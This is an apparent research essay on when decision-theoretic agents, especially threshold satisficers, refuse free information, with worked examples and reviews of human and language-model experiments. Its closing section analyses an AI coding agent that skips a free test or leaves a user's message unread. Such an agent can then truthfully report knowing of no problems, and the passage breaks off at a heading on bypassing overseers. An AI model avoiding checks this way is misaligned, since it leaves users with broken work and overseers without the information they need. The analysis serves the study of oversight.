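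So far Sally has always taken the first acceptable prize. Suppose instead that after heads she takes the second prize with probability q. With a second prize of 12, seeing the coin is then worth

½ × 8 + ½ × (9 + 3q) = 8.5 + 1.5q,

which reaches 9 when q is at least 1/3. Below that she refuses to look. At 1/3 or above, looking and not looking are both acceptable, so she has no reason to refuse, though she has no reason to accept either. In BruceyB's original, the corresponding value is 8.5 + 0.5q, and she refuses unless she is certain to wait. The table gives the value of seeing the coin, which she refuses wherever it is below 9.

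| After heads, Sally | Second prize 10 | Second prize 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first prize | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Tosses her own coin | 8.75 | 9.25 |
| Takes the larger prize | 9 | 10 |

Let v be the expected value of what the satisficer would choose without the news, and let w be the average, over the possible signals, of the expected value of what it would choose after each one. In general, the satisficer refuses the news exactly when w is less than both v and its threshold t. If w is at least t, the news is acceptable. If w is below t and v is greater than w, the satisficer refuses, either because only v reaches the threshold or because neither does and v is higher.

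For w to be below t, some signal must leave the agent with no acceptable option, since otherwise every term in the average would be at least t. Without such a signal, a threshold satisficer never has to refuse the information, however badly it breaks ties. For w to be below v, the agent must take less than the best option after some other signal, because Good's proof shows that w is at least v for an agent that always takes the best option.

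The agent falls below the threshold overall (w < t) if its slack after good news, weighted by the chance of good news, is smaller than its shortfall after bad news, weighted by the chance of bad news. In the game with 12, that means ½ × 3q < ½ × 1, which again gives q < 1/3. If heads came up nine times in ten, the agent would refuse only if q were below about 0.04, because an occasional 12 would be enough to make up for a rare 8.

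Sally normally refuses to look at the coin because she has an acceptable plan without looking and would lose it if she looked. She can also refuse when she has no acceptable plan. If tails pays 4, for example, waiting is worth 8 and looking is worth 6.5. Both are below her threshold of 9, so she acts like a maximiser and waits. Looking is worth less because she would go back to settling for 9 after heads. If tails pays 9 or more, she no longer refuses, because she has an acceptable prize either way.

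Whether Sally refuses to look depends on her threshold as well as the prizes. Suppose the prizes are still 8 for tails and 9 or 12 for heads. If her threshold is 8.5 or less, seeing the coin is acceptable even if she always takes the 9. If it is above 9, she turns down the 9 after heads and waits, as a maximiser would. She refuses to look only if her threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. An agent that already had half a paperclip and counted it towards its target would fall outside this range and wouldn't mind looking.

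That range is narrow because the host offers only two prizes. Suppose that after heads he raises his offer gradually from 8 to 12, and Sally stops him as soon as he reaches her threshold, t. She then gets t after heads and 8 after tails, an average of (8 + t)/2. For any threshold between 8 and 12, this is less than both t and the average of 10 she could get by committing to wait, so she refuses to look. A satisficer should be more likely to refuse information when it can stop as soon as it has enough, as it can in most tasks that involve producing or collecting something.

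In the umbrella example at the start, by contrast, the agent doesn't refuse the forecast at any threshold t. The umbrella is worth 7 whatever the forecast. If t is 7 or less, the umbrella is acceptable after both forecasts. If t is above 7, the umbrella is never acceptable, so after a forecast of dry weather the agent either has one acceptable option, which is also the best, or has none and takes the best.

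A satisficer would pay for some information. Suppose it can guess how a coin landed, winning 10 paperclips if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and its threshold is 9. Without looking at the coin, either guess has an expected value of 5. If it looks, it wins 10. It would give up 1 paperclip to look, because it would still reach its threshold. If it had to give up c paperclips, with c between 1 and 5, neither option would reach the threshold, but it would still look because 10 − c is more than 5. With a threshold of 4, a blind guess is already acceptable, so the agent has no reason to look, even though looking would double its expected prize.

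### Accurate news is the kind it refuses

The card agent accepts perfect information and refuses some partial information. Sally can do the reverse. Suppose the first prize is 9.5 instead of 9, the second is 12, and a stagehand offers to peek at the coin and give her a report that is right 90% of the time. After a report of heads, taking the first prize is worth 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.35, so Sally settles for it. After a report of tails, nothing is acceptable, and her best choice is to wait, which is worth 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.4. The average is 8.875. Waiting without a report is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10, so she refuses the report.

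If the stagehand is right 70% of the time, the first prize is worth 9.05 after a report of heads, and she takes it. After a report of tails, waiting is worth 9.2. The average is now 9.125, and she can accept. The dividing line is an accuracy of 80%. Below about 67%, she would wait whatever he reported, so hearing him would make no difference. A report harms her when it is bad enough to leave her with no acceptable option, and an unreliable stagehand can't deliver news that bad.

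The coin gives Sally perfect information, since once she has seen it each choice leads to a known prize. Schlee's theorem on perfect information doesn't apply to her, because she violates weak dominance. She considers a sure 9 as good as a sure 12, so by weak dominance, replacing the 12 with a 9 in a lottery shouldn't make the lottery worse for her. But if the lottery gives 12 on heads and 8 on tails, the replacement lowers its expected value from 10 to 8.5, which is below her threshold.

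She meets the theorem's other conditions. She values a lottery at its expected value or t, whichever is smaller, and this measure is continuous and unaffected by past risks. An agent that broke every tie in favour of the larger prize because it preferred that prize would satisfy weak dominance, but it would be a maximiser.

Operations researchers ran into a related problem in the 1970s with chance-constrained programming, in which a planner looks for the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of failure below a limit. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which sample information and perfect information both had negative value, and perfect information had the lower value.

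For example, suppose a town may accept at most a 10% chance that water comes over its flood wall. A low wall costs 1 and holds in 95 years out of 100, and a high wall costs 5 and always holds. Without a forecast, the town builds the low wall for 1. With a perfect forecast, it learns in five years out of 100 that the low wall will fail and must build the high one, which raises its average cost to 1.2. A forecast that predicts only three of the five floods raises the average cost to 1.12, because in the other 97 years the low wall fails about 2% of the time, which the rule allows. Perfect information is therefore worth −0.2 and the poorer forecast −0.12, the same ranking as in Blau's example. The perfect forecast also keeps the town dry every year, but the rule doesn't count lowering an already acceptable risk as a benefit.

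Jagannathan later rewrote such problems so that the planner maximises a utility function, and the negative values of information went away. If a flood costs the town 40, for instance, the low wall costs 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3 on average, and a perfect forecast saves 1.8. LaValle replied in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* that the rewritten problem is not equivalent to the original, so the absence of negative values there doesn't refute Blau's example. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau 1987) used one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples to illustrate that the original framework also couldn't easily account for the value of information on its own terms. LaValle's objection applies to satisficers too, since the most obvious repair replaces the agent with a different one.

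### Capping the utility instead

That repair is to cap the agent's utility at the threshold. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the two designs place the cap differently. If x is the number of paperclips, a threshold satisficer cares about min(E[x], 9), and an agent with capped utility cares about E[min(x, 9)]. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields 10 paperclips in expectation, so the threshold satisficer finds the gamble acceptable. The capped agent values it at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, practically nothing.

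The capped agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies independence and never refuses free information. In the game with 12, it values both plans at ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, and seeing the coin changes nothing. It loses nothing by taking 9 paperclips instead of 12, because it has no use for the other three.

An agent whose utility is capped at nine paperclips has a drawback that the threshold satisficer lacks. Armstrong's satisficer is content once it is 90% sure of having built ten paperclips, since the expected number is then 9. The capped agent values that position at only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and it can raise the figure by recounting the paperclips and replacing any that are missing. Armstrong describes such an agent as obsessively counting the ones it already has. Capping the utility therefore removes the aversion to information, but it also makes the agent keep seeking certainty beyond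 an ordinary level of confidence.

One can keep the threshold on expected value and have the agent choose whole strategies in advance, as a resolute agent does. Commenters called such an agent an updateless satisficer. In the game with 12, it picks waiting, the only strategy that reaches 9, and keeps to it after heads. Armstrong took such cases to show that an updateless satisficer would behave like a maximiser in many situations. But another commenter noted that its tie-breaking rule still applies whenever more than one strategy reaches the threshold. If tails paid 9.5, taking the first prize would be worth 9.25 and waiting 10.75, so the updateless satisficer could do either.

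### An agent that must stay above its threshold

A satisficer as defined here checks its threshold when it makes a choice and doesn't mind falling below it later. One commenter imagined offering a satisficer either 20 paperclips for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of an enormous number and a 10% chance of none. The commenter expected it to want the certain 20, because only that option guarantees that it will still be satisfied afterwards. Replies under Armstrong's post rejected this, since both options reach the threshold and the satisficer is indifferent between them. It would prefer the certain 20 only if it were also required to keep its expected value from ever falling below the threshold. One reply warned that an agent with that requirement would "simply blind itself or turn itself off" once it had reached the threshold, because then no new information could lower its expected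 value.

Suppose the threshold is 9 paperclips and the agent's expected value is now 10. Some news would change this to 10.5 with probability 0.95 or to 0.5 with probability 0.05. The average is 0.95 × 10.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 10, so hearing the news doesn't lower the expected value on average, and the agent may not even have a choice to make. An ordinary threshold satisficer has no objection to hearing it. An agent that must keep its expected value above 9 has a 5% chance of breaking its rule if it listens, so it refuses, and it would pay as much as 1 paperclip to avoid hearing the news.

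The agent refuses the news even when hearing it would help. If it could respond to bad news with repairs that raised its expected value from 0.5 to 8, listening would be worth 0.95 × 10.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 10.375 on average. It would still refuse, because 8 is below its threshold of 9. It would listen only if the repairs could raise the value to at least 9.

If the agent's threshold is 9 and its expected value is 10, it can hear any news that couldn't lower that value by more than 1. Each piece of mildly bad news reduces this slack. Once its expected value has fallen to exactly 9, it must refuse any news that might change its estimate and that it couldn't act on. The average of the new estimates has to equal the old one, so if the estimate might rise, it might also fall.

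No tie-breaking rule would make this agent willing to see the coin. In the game with 12, it refuses even if it would always take the larger prize, because tails leaves it with 8. Unlike Sally, who objects to how she will use the good news, this agent objects to the bad news itself.

### An agent that keeps its expected value within a range

Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don't become maximisers*, looked for agents that wouldn't turn themselves into maximisers. A satisficer can always become a maximiser, because maximising is compatible with reaching a threshold. An agent that wants its expected utility to lie between a lower and an upper bound usually can't, because a maximiser might exceed the upper bound.

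In his example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. Someone removes one action at random, and the agent chooses from the other two. There are three possible pairs with two options in each, so the agent has eight deterministic policies. Six of these rank the actions consistently, and all six have an expected utility outside the range. The other two are cyclic. In one, the agent chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, for an average of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5. Choosing at random also averages 5. So the agent would accept choosing at random or either cyclic policy, though no expected-utility maximiser could follow the cyclic ones.

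Armstrong argues that information can't have negative value for an agent that can modify itself before the information arrives, because the agent can make itself ignore it, but that an agent that can't do this may pay to stay ignorant or to forget. For example, an agent that knows each action's utility might erase that knowledge so that its later self chooses at random and averages a utility of 5.

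The discussion under the post considers an agent that wants its probability for some claim to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video tape that would show whether the claim is true. If its probability is already in that range, it shouldn't watch the tape. If its probability is 0.3, it can't arrange to be persuaded, because its possible later probabilities must average 0.3. It can still choose how the evidence is spread out, which Armstrong calls "playing the variance". For example, it might have an unreliable person watch the tape and describe it vaguely, which could give it, say, a 20% chance of ending up within the range. A different source could raise that chance to 75% by moving the agent to 0.4 three times in four and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.3. So such an agent seeks some information and avoids other information, in both cases to get or keep its probability within the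 range and not to find out whether the claim is true.

### Carrying the target forward

Sally gets into trouble because she holds herself to 9 after heads, although she has already run the risk of getting only 8. Aspiration-based agents, which aim at a target instead of maximising, are designed to adjust that target after each observation. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the basic algorithm, which is for an agent whose expected total should equal a given number.

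1. It works out the lowest and the highest expected total that each available action could lead to.
2. It gives each action a target of its own, as close to the current target as that action's range allows.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and one whose target is no lower, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the current target.
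4. After seeing what happened, it sets its new target at the same relative position in the new range.

For example, an agent might want 2.5 apples on average. If it takes the bus to the market, it arrives in time two times out of three, and it can then buy 3 apples or 6. The bus trip can yield between 2 and 4 apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the agent arrives in time, its target moves to a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it doesn't, its target is 0. Two thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, so the overall average is unchanged. There is a proof that this works in general, as long as the original target is achievable and the agent's model of the world predicts correctly.

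Suppose an agent of this kind plays Sally's show with a target of 9 and a second prize of 12. Playing can yield between 8.5 and 10 on average, and 9 is a third of the way up that range. After heads the range is 9 to 12, so the target rises to 10, which is a third of the way up the new range. The agent reaches it by taking the 12 with probability 1/3. Sally stops refusing to look at the same value of q, because the rise in the target after good news exactly offsets the shortfall after bad news.

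The agent loses nothing by looking, because it can still reach its target. Looking doesn't help it in this game either, since without seeing the coin it would have chosen the waiting plan with probability 1/3.

As with Machina's agents, the satisficer's choice depends on outcomes that can no longer happen. If tails had paid 8.5 instead of 8, the range for playing would have been 8.75 to 10.25, the target after heads would have been 9.5, and the agent would have taken the 12 with probability 1/6. To predict its choice, an observer needs to know its current target as well as its options.

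The guarantee also requires that nobody resets the target halfway. If someone gives the agent a fresh target of 9 after the toss, it takes the 9 after heads but can get only 8 after tails, so it averages 8.5, as Sally does. A similar difficulty arises in optimal stopping. *On the time consistent solution to optimal stopping problems with expectation constraint* (2023) studies an agent that decides when to stop a random process, subject to a limit on its expected waiting time. Without the limit, the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plan, but the limit can make them differ, because time passes while the original constraint still has to hold.

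Aspirations can also be ranges, and a range that extends up to the highest achievable value describes something close to a satisficer. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to ranges and to several quantities at once. The extended method guarantees that the expected total stays inside the original aspiration set by shifting the set after each observation and shrinking it where it doesn't fit.

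Suppose the aspiration in Sally's show is anything from 9 to 10, where 10 is the best that playing can yield. The midpoint, 9.5, is two thirds of the way from 8.5 to 10. After heads, the range keeps its width and is centred at 11, two thirds of the way from 9 to 12. It therefore runs from 10.5 to 11.5, so the agent must take the 12 with a probability between 1/2 and 5/6. Averaging its expected payoff after heads with the 8 it gets on tails gives between 9.25 and 9.75, which is within the original range.

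So after heads, the agent may neither settle for the 9 nor take the 12 for certain. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts out as a satisficer can come to avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would, as it does here. They also mention a variant for a single quantity that maps both ends of the range instead of shifting it. In Sally's show, this variant would give a range of 10 to 12 after heads, so the agent could take the 12 with any probability from a third to 1.

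## Testing whether a decision maker avoids information for this reason

The card agent and Sally the Satisficer turn down information because of how they rank lotteries. People also turn down information for many other reasons, and a refusal alone doesn't show which reason applies. A test has to offer true, free information that could change the subject's choice, record what the subject would pay to get or avoid it, and check whether the same subject violates independence.

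Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, list other reasons for avoiding information, including anxiety, fear of disappointment or regret, a wish to stay optimistic, and attachment to existing beliefs. For several of these they cite a 2017 review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein. People might also want to avoid the effort of reading. Because one person may have several of these motives at once, we can't learn how common Wakker's kind of refusal is by counting everyday refusals.

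### The Heidelberg experiment

Kops and Pasichnichenko tested 115 people at the University of Heidelberg in late 2019. They used two boxes of 21 balls. In each box, five balls were green and numbered 1, and five were blue and numbered 2. Each of the other eleven was either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, and the subjects didn't know how many there were of each kind.

Subjects first bet on a ball from one box without knowing its colour. They could bet that its number was 1 or 2, which had a 10/21 chance of winning, or that it was 3 or 4, which had an 11/21 chance. A winning bet paid €10 and a losing one €4. The experimenters then announced the colour of a ball from the other box, and subjects chose between the same two bets on that ball, with every prize €0.50 higher. Finally, they chose which of their two bets to keep.

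Learning the colour makes the odds harder to judge. If the ball is green, its number is 1 or 3, and the chance of a 3 could be anything from 0 to 11/16. Without knowing the colour, a person betting on 3 or 4 doesn't face this uncertainty, because fewer 3s means more 4s. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning would therefore give up money to bet without learning the colour. If she thinks there are between four and seven balls numbered 3, she needs a bonus of €0.48 to accept the informed bet. If she thinks there could be any number from 0 to 11, she needs about €1.27.

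Of the 115 subjects, 71 (61.7%) kept the uninformed bet and gave up the €0.50. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs about both boxes would have taken the informed bet.

The experiment also measured attitudes to unknown odds. Subjects chose between a bet that won on a 1 and a bet that won on a 3, then chose again after 4 was made a winning number for both bets. Someone who dislikes unknown odds picks the 1 in the first choice and the 3 in the second. Like the red card in the card example, the 4 gives the same result under both bets, so switching from the 1 to the 3 is the counterpart of an independence violation for unknown odds.

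| Attitude to unknown odds | Subjects | Gave up €0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| Neutral | 68 | 37 (54%) |
| Seeking | 8 | 4 (50%) |

Subjects averse to unknown odds were significantly more likely to avoid the informed bet. But 41 of the 71 who avoided it didn't show that aversion, so either two questions are too few to classify people reliably or many of the 41 had another reason. The published version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), reports that neither a wish to avoid complexity nor information of uncertain reliability can reproduce the result.

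Most of these subjects also don't fit Wakker's explanation, in which an agent refuses news because it foresees that the news will change its choice. Of the 71, about 43 bet on the same numbers with and without the colour. These 43 seem closer to Li's agent, which dislikes partial news even when it has only one bet and can't change it.

Subjects in the experiment had no chance to refuse the information, because the experimenters announced the colour before handing out the decision sheets. The subjects compared a bet on one ball with a bet on another, which shows how they valued their position once they had the news, but not whether they would have foreseen this and declined the news if someone had offered it. Because the experiment used a single bonus of €0.50, it also doesn't measure how much more they would have given up.

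### Pricing several signals

*The price for instrumentally valuable information* (Bricet, 2018) proposes a design for measuring that price more closely but reports no results.

Subjects bet on the colour of a ball from a bag of 100 blue and red balls, winning €15 if they are right and €5 if they are wrong. One bag has 50 of each colour. In the second, a random draw makes every possible mix equally likely, and in the third, subjects don't know how likely each mix is. Before betting on the second or third bag, a subject may get a sample of 1, 5, 20, 50 or 200 balls drawn with replacement. She chooses between the bet and a series of sure amounts, and the amount at which she switches measures the bet's value to her. The value of a sample is the bet's value with it minus the bet's value without it.

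To someone who values a bet at its average prize, the bet on the second bag is worth €10 without a sample. One draw raises its value to €11.70, since a bag that has just produced a blue ball will produce another 67% of the time, and twenty draws raise it to about €12.40. The sure amounts on Bricet's list go up in steps of €1, from €5.50 to €14.50. Both values fall between €11.50 and €12.50, so she would record both as €12. The list would need finer steps to show whether subjects value better information more.

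A bigger obstacle to finding refusals with this design is that subjects announce their whole strategy before they see the sample, for example "bet on blue if at least 11 of the 20 draws are blue". Bricet requires this because Li and Zhou's theorem assumes commitment, and she notes that without it some subjects might reject the information. But an agent that can commit has no reason to refuse free information. Running the experiment both with and without commitment would be more useful, because commitment changes what the information is worth to the card agent but not to an expected-utility maximiser.

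Bricet also considers how to pay subjects. Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one chosen at random, as Kops and Pasichnichenko did. Suppose an experimenter asks the card agent to choose between a sure 100 points and a 10/11 chance of 130. The question has a 0.11 chance of counting, and if it doesn't count, the agent gets 100. The agent is then choosing between the safe plan and the gamble plan, so it picks the sure 100. It would take the gamble if this were the only question, so the payment method hides its violation of independence.

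In Bricet's design, each subject starts with a sealed envelope containing the question she will be paid for. This helps if she thinks of which question counts as already settled, but has no effect if she multiplies out all the probabilities, as Wakker's agent does.

### Measuring the violation

The usual test for independence violations compares two choices, like those Wakker gave his subjects. Many of them switched to the larger prize once both prizes were unlikely. Economists call this the common ratio effect, a version of the Allais pattern. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a count in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the effect, but argues that the test is biased against expected utility when people's choices are partly random.

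An agent that satisfies independence can appear to violate it systematically if it makes more mistakes when two options are close. Mixing both options with a third brings them closer together. Suppose the agent picks the better option 90% of the time in the original choice and 60% of the time in the mixed one. It will then show the Allais pattern in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases and the opposite pattern in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%, although its underlying preferences never change.

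A better measure is how much each option is worth to the subject. In the card example, the experimenter can raise the gamble's winning prize until the subject switches to it. An expected-utility maximiser switches at the same prize whether or not it knows that the card is blue, and if it simply averages points, that prize is 110. The card agent switches at 121 in one case and 299 in the other, and the gap between them measures the violation.

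The size of a subject's violation matters. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that changing the mixing probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile a set of Allais-type choices with the independence axiom. A subject whose violation is this small may have little reason to pay to avoid information.

Even a clear reversal can have another explanation. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that, on the philosopher Isaac Levi's account, someone may show the Allais pattern without violating independence, because she can't compare some of the options. She would then resemble Bradley and Steele's committee, which may pay to avoid information but never has to. Offering a small bonus for one option can help to distinguish her from someone who is indifferent, since the bonus would settle the choice for the indifferent person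 but perhaps not for her.

Regret is another possible explanation, as LaValle suspected. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that Allais's choices can be consistent with independence if regret is counted as part of the outcomes. A tester can reduce the effect of regret by never revealing the card's number to a subject who took the sure prize.

### Language models choosing between lotteries

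In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on four axioms of expected-utility theory, including independence. To test independence, they asked each model to choose between two lotteries, mixed both with a third, and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't.

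This is weak evidence about the models' own attitudes to risk, because the independence questions included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. The printed example is also too easy. It offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so the card agent would pass this question too.

Tak and colleagues' other tasks are more informative because they set no goal. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average prize exceeded the sure amount, and it weighted probabilities close to their stated values. A model that did this consistently would satisfy independence and have no reason to refuse free information.

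But that behaviour depended on the prompt. When the researchers told the model to act frightened, it almost never gambled, and it gave even high probabilities little weight. Its probability curve bent in the same direction as the card agent's, which squares each chance. The same model might therefore satisfy independence under one prompt and violate it under another, so a result from a single prompt wouldn't establish a stable preference.

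Most of the models also chose an urn with known 50/50 odds over one with unknown odds nearly every time, more consistently than people typically do. This suggests that an experiment like the Heidelberg one might find that language models avoid information. But nothing in the question favoured either colour, so an indifferent model that always broke ties towards the known urn would give the same answers. To find out whether a model dislikes unknown odds, one would have to offer it slightly more money for choosing the unknown urn.

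It is also unclear whether a model cares about imaginary money. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the larger Qwen3-8B reasoned that it couldn't receive money and decided to answer "Indifferent", but then answered $30.

The order of the options can also affect the answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that some models favoured one position when two investment portfolios were nearly identical. A model loses nothing by this when the portfolios are identical, but a tester could mistake it for a preference about information. She should swap the order of "hear the colour" and "don't hear it" and check whether the answer changes.

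### Language models deciding whether to look

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) is the closest study of language models seeking or avoiding information. It asked GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether to launch a system in areas such as healthcare and cybersecurity. The models could inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned 0.

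In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models inspected every time when doing so was free and created no obligations. When it cost 60 points, they inspected much less often.

| | Free, no obligation | Costs 60 points | Free, but may delay or cancel the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |

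An agent can be right to skip an expensive inspection. Suppose inspection always finds a problem if there is one, and launching with a problem always fails. Inspecting saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, so to an agent that averages points it is worth 15 points if the chance of a problem is 10%, 60 if it is 40% and 105 if it is 70%. If the inspection costs 60 points, the agent should skip it when the chance is 10% and pay for it when the chance is 70%.

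The last column doesn't show an aversion to free information either, because in those cases inspecting could get the launch cancelled. When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty to fix any problem, o3 inspected 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%.

The 100% figures are also weaker evidence for independence than they look because, on the same assumptions, the card agent would always accept a free inspection. It would even give up more points for one than an agent that averages points. If the chance of a problem is 10%, the card agent values launching without looking at −150 + 250 × 0.9² = 52.5 and inspecting first at 100 × 0.9² = 81. It would therefore give up as many as 28.5 points to inspect, almost twice the averaging agent's 15.

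Tafveez's main experiment ran each model five times on each of 900 scenarios. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points. Raising the severity of the possible problem had a much larger effect, increasing o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%. The points at stake were the same at every level of severity, so the models seem to have responded to something besides the points, perhaps the harm to patients or customers. This makes sense in a safety test, but it means that points don't fully measure how much the models valued inspecting.

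The models' explanations don't settle why they skipped. Nearly all cited expected value, including those from o3, which skipped most often. The explanations often mentioned the probability of a problem, though changing it seldom changed the decision. They rarely mentioned how the evidence was presented, which could change the decision.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could forecast the results of training runs. When given tools, both agents opened the code and searched for related work, but this made Opus only slightly more accurate, on one type of run, and Sol no more accurate. Their willingness to look for information doesn't establish how much they would pay for it, or whether they would ever pay to avoid it.

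### A test that measures both

None of these studies measures both refusal of free information and independence violations in the same language model, and no published study appears to. The card example can be turned into a study that measures both, in people or in models.

The tester first finds the prize at which the subject switches to the gamble when it knows the card is blue, and the prize at which it switches when it doesn't know the colour. She repeats the questions with different wording and swaps the order of the options. If the subject is a language model, it can answer each question in a fresh session where only that question counts, which avoids the problem with random payment. This is harder with people, because they remember the earlier questions.

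She then offers the subject 0.5 points to hear the colour before it chooses. Suppose the subject is the card agent. If the winning prize is 115, hearing the colour wouldn't change its choice, so it should take the bonus. If the prize is 130, hearing the colour would leave it 1.69 points worse off, so it should refuse. Finally, she repeats the offer at 130 after letting the subject commit to its choice. The table shows what different subjects would do.

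| Subject | Prize 115 | Prize 130 | Prize 130, choice locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Card agent, sophisticated | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Card agent, naive or resolute | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Someone who dreads the news or dislikes reading it | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The last row assumes that the dread or effort outweighs half a point. A subject like this refuses all three offers, while the sophisticated card agent refuses only the one that would change its choice for the worse. The tester can also raise the bonus at 130 until the subject accepts, and check whether this happens at 1.69 points, as the subject's choices between lotteries predict.

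A subject that accepts every offer of free information may still violate independence. The gap between its two switching prizes would reveal the violation, and its choice after a blue card would show whether it is naive or resolute. The tester can also ask the subject beforehand what it expects to choose, since a naive agent will predict its own choice incorrectly.

Bad updating is harder to rule out. Neth's expected-utility maximiser, which doubts that it will handle evidence correctly, might also refuse at 130 and accept once its choice is locked in. Its two switching prizes should be the same, but the tester should also ask it for the chance of winning after a blue card. The correct answer is 10/11. This check matters for AI systems that use a language model to estimate the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a method, run with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that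 asks the user a question only if the expected improvement in the final decision exceeds the cost of asking. By Good's theorem, a free question can't have a negative value under this rule. But if the model's beliefs after the possible answers don't average back to its original belief, the calculated value can be negative even when independence isn't violated.

Testing a threshold satisficer requires a different game, such as Sally's show with a first prize of 9.5. Waiting is at least as good as taking that prize whatever the coin shows, so every agent in the table except the one that dislikes news would accept a bonus of 0.1 paperclips to hear the stagehand's report, however accurate it was. Sally would refuse the report that was 90% accurate, because accepting would be worth only 8.975 even with the bonus. She could accept the one that was 70% accurate. A tester who doesn't know the threshold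 would have to repeat the offer with larger and smaller prizes.

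## What information avoidance would mean for oversight

If an AI system turned down information as Sally does, it would mostly do so in the middle of a task, without anyone explicitly offering the information. Its overseers would want to know what it had missed. The system learns about its task from test results, error logs, answers to its questions and notices that an instruction has changed, while the overseers learn about the system from its reports, its logs and the work it hands over. Wakker's argument and the results about satisficers concern only what the system learns, and they give it no reason to hide what it already knows.

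An agent that avoids learning can leave its overseers uninformed, because it can't report the result of a test it never ran. If they ask whether it knows of any problems, it can truthfully answer no. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that requiring AI agents to disclose material information to their users seems reasonable, but that it is unclear what an agent "knows" or "should know". A duty to disclose would have to cover what the agent should have found out. Otherwise, an agent could satisfy it by not looking.

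### A coding agent that skips a free test

Suppose a threshold satisficer writes software and accepts any option with an expected score of at least 0.80. Its program needs a library that has a 0.8 chance of being compatible with the user's system. The agent can build thoroughly, build quickly, or stop and ask the user what to do.

| | Compatible (0.8) | Not compatible (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
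| Thorough build | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Quick build | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Stop and ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Without more information, only the thorough build is acceptable. A free test would show whether the library is compatible. If it is, both builds reach 0.80, and we can suppose the agent takes the quick one. If it isn't, nothing reaches 0.80, and the best choice is to stop and ask. Testing therefore gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is below 0.80. A sophisticated agent foresees this and skips the test.

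The agent could give up as much as 0.04 to avoid the test and still reach its threshold. Like Sally, it would give up even more, any amount below 0.10, which is the difference between 0.84 and 0.74. A maximiser would build thoroughly after a pass and ask after a failure, for an average of 0.90, so the test is worth 0.06 to it.

As with Sally, whether the agent refuses depends on the tie-breaking rule and the threshold. If it chose the thorough build at least three times in eight after a pass, it would have no reason to refuse. With these three options, it refuses only if its threshold is above 0.74 and no higher than 0.80. But if it can build to any standard up to the thorough one, and stops as soon as it has done enough, it refuses at any threshold between 0.5 and 0.925.

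Given how the agent breaks ties, skipping the test gives both the agent and the user a better average score, but the user loses a warning. In one project in five, the agent delivers a build that looks careful but doesn't work, and nobody knows until someone runs it. In each of those cases, a maximiser would have asked the user a question instead.

The agent may also run a less reliable test. Suppose a test always passes compatible libraries but catches only half of incompatible ones. After a pass, the chance that the library is compatible is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The quick build is worth only 0.73, so the agent has to build thoroughly. Testing averages 0.87, which is acceptable. An overseer who sees the agent run this test can't infer that it would run a reliable one.

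The same figures apply to a message the agent hasn't opened. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the user has changed her requirements, in which case a build that follows the old ones would score 0.2. An agent that settles for the quick build once it knows nothing has changed will prefer not to check its messages. It is avoiding free information only if it already aims at whatever the user currently wants. If it aims at the old requirements, and reading the message would change its aims and therefore how it values the outcomes, even an expected-utility maximiser may have reason to leave the message unread.

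### Why an expected-utility agent might bypass its overseers

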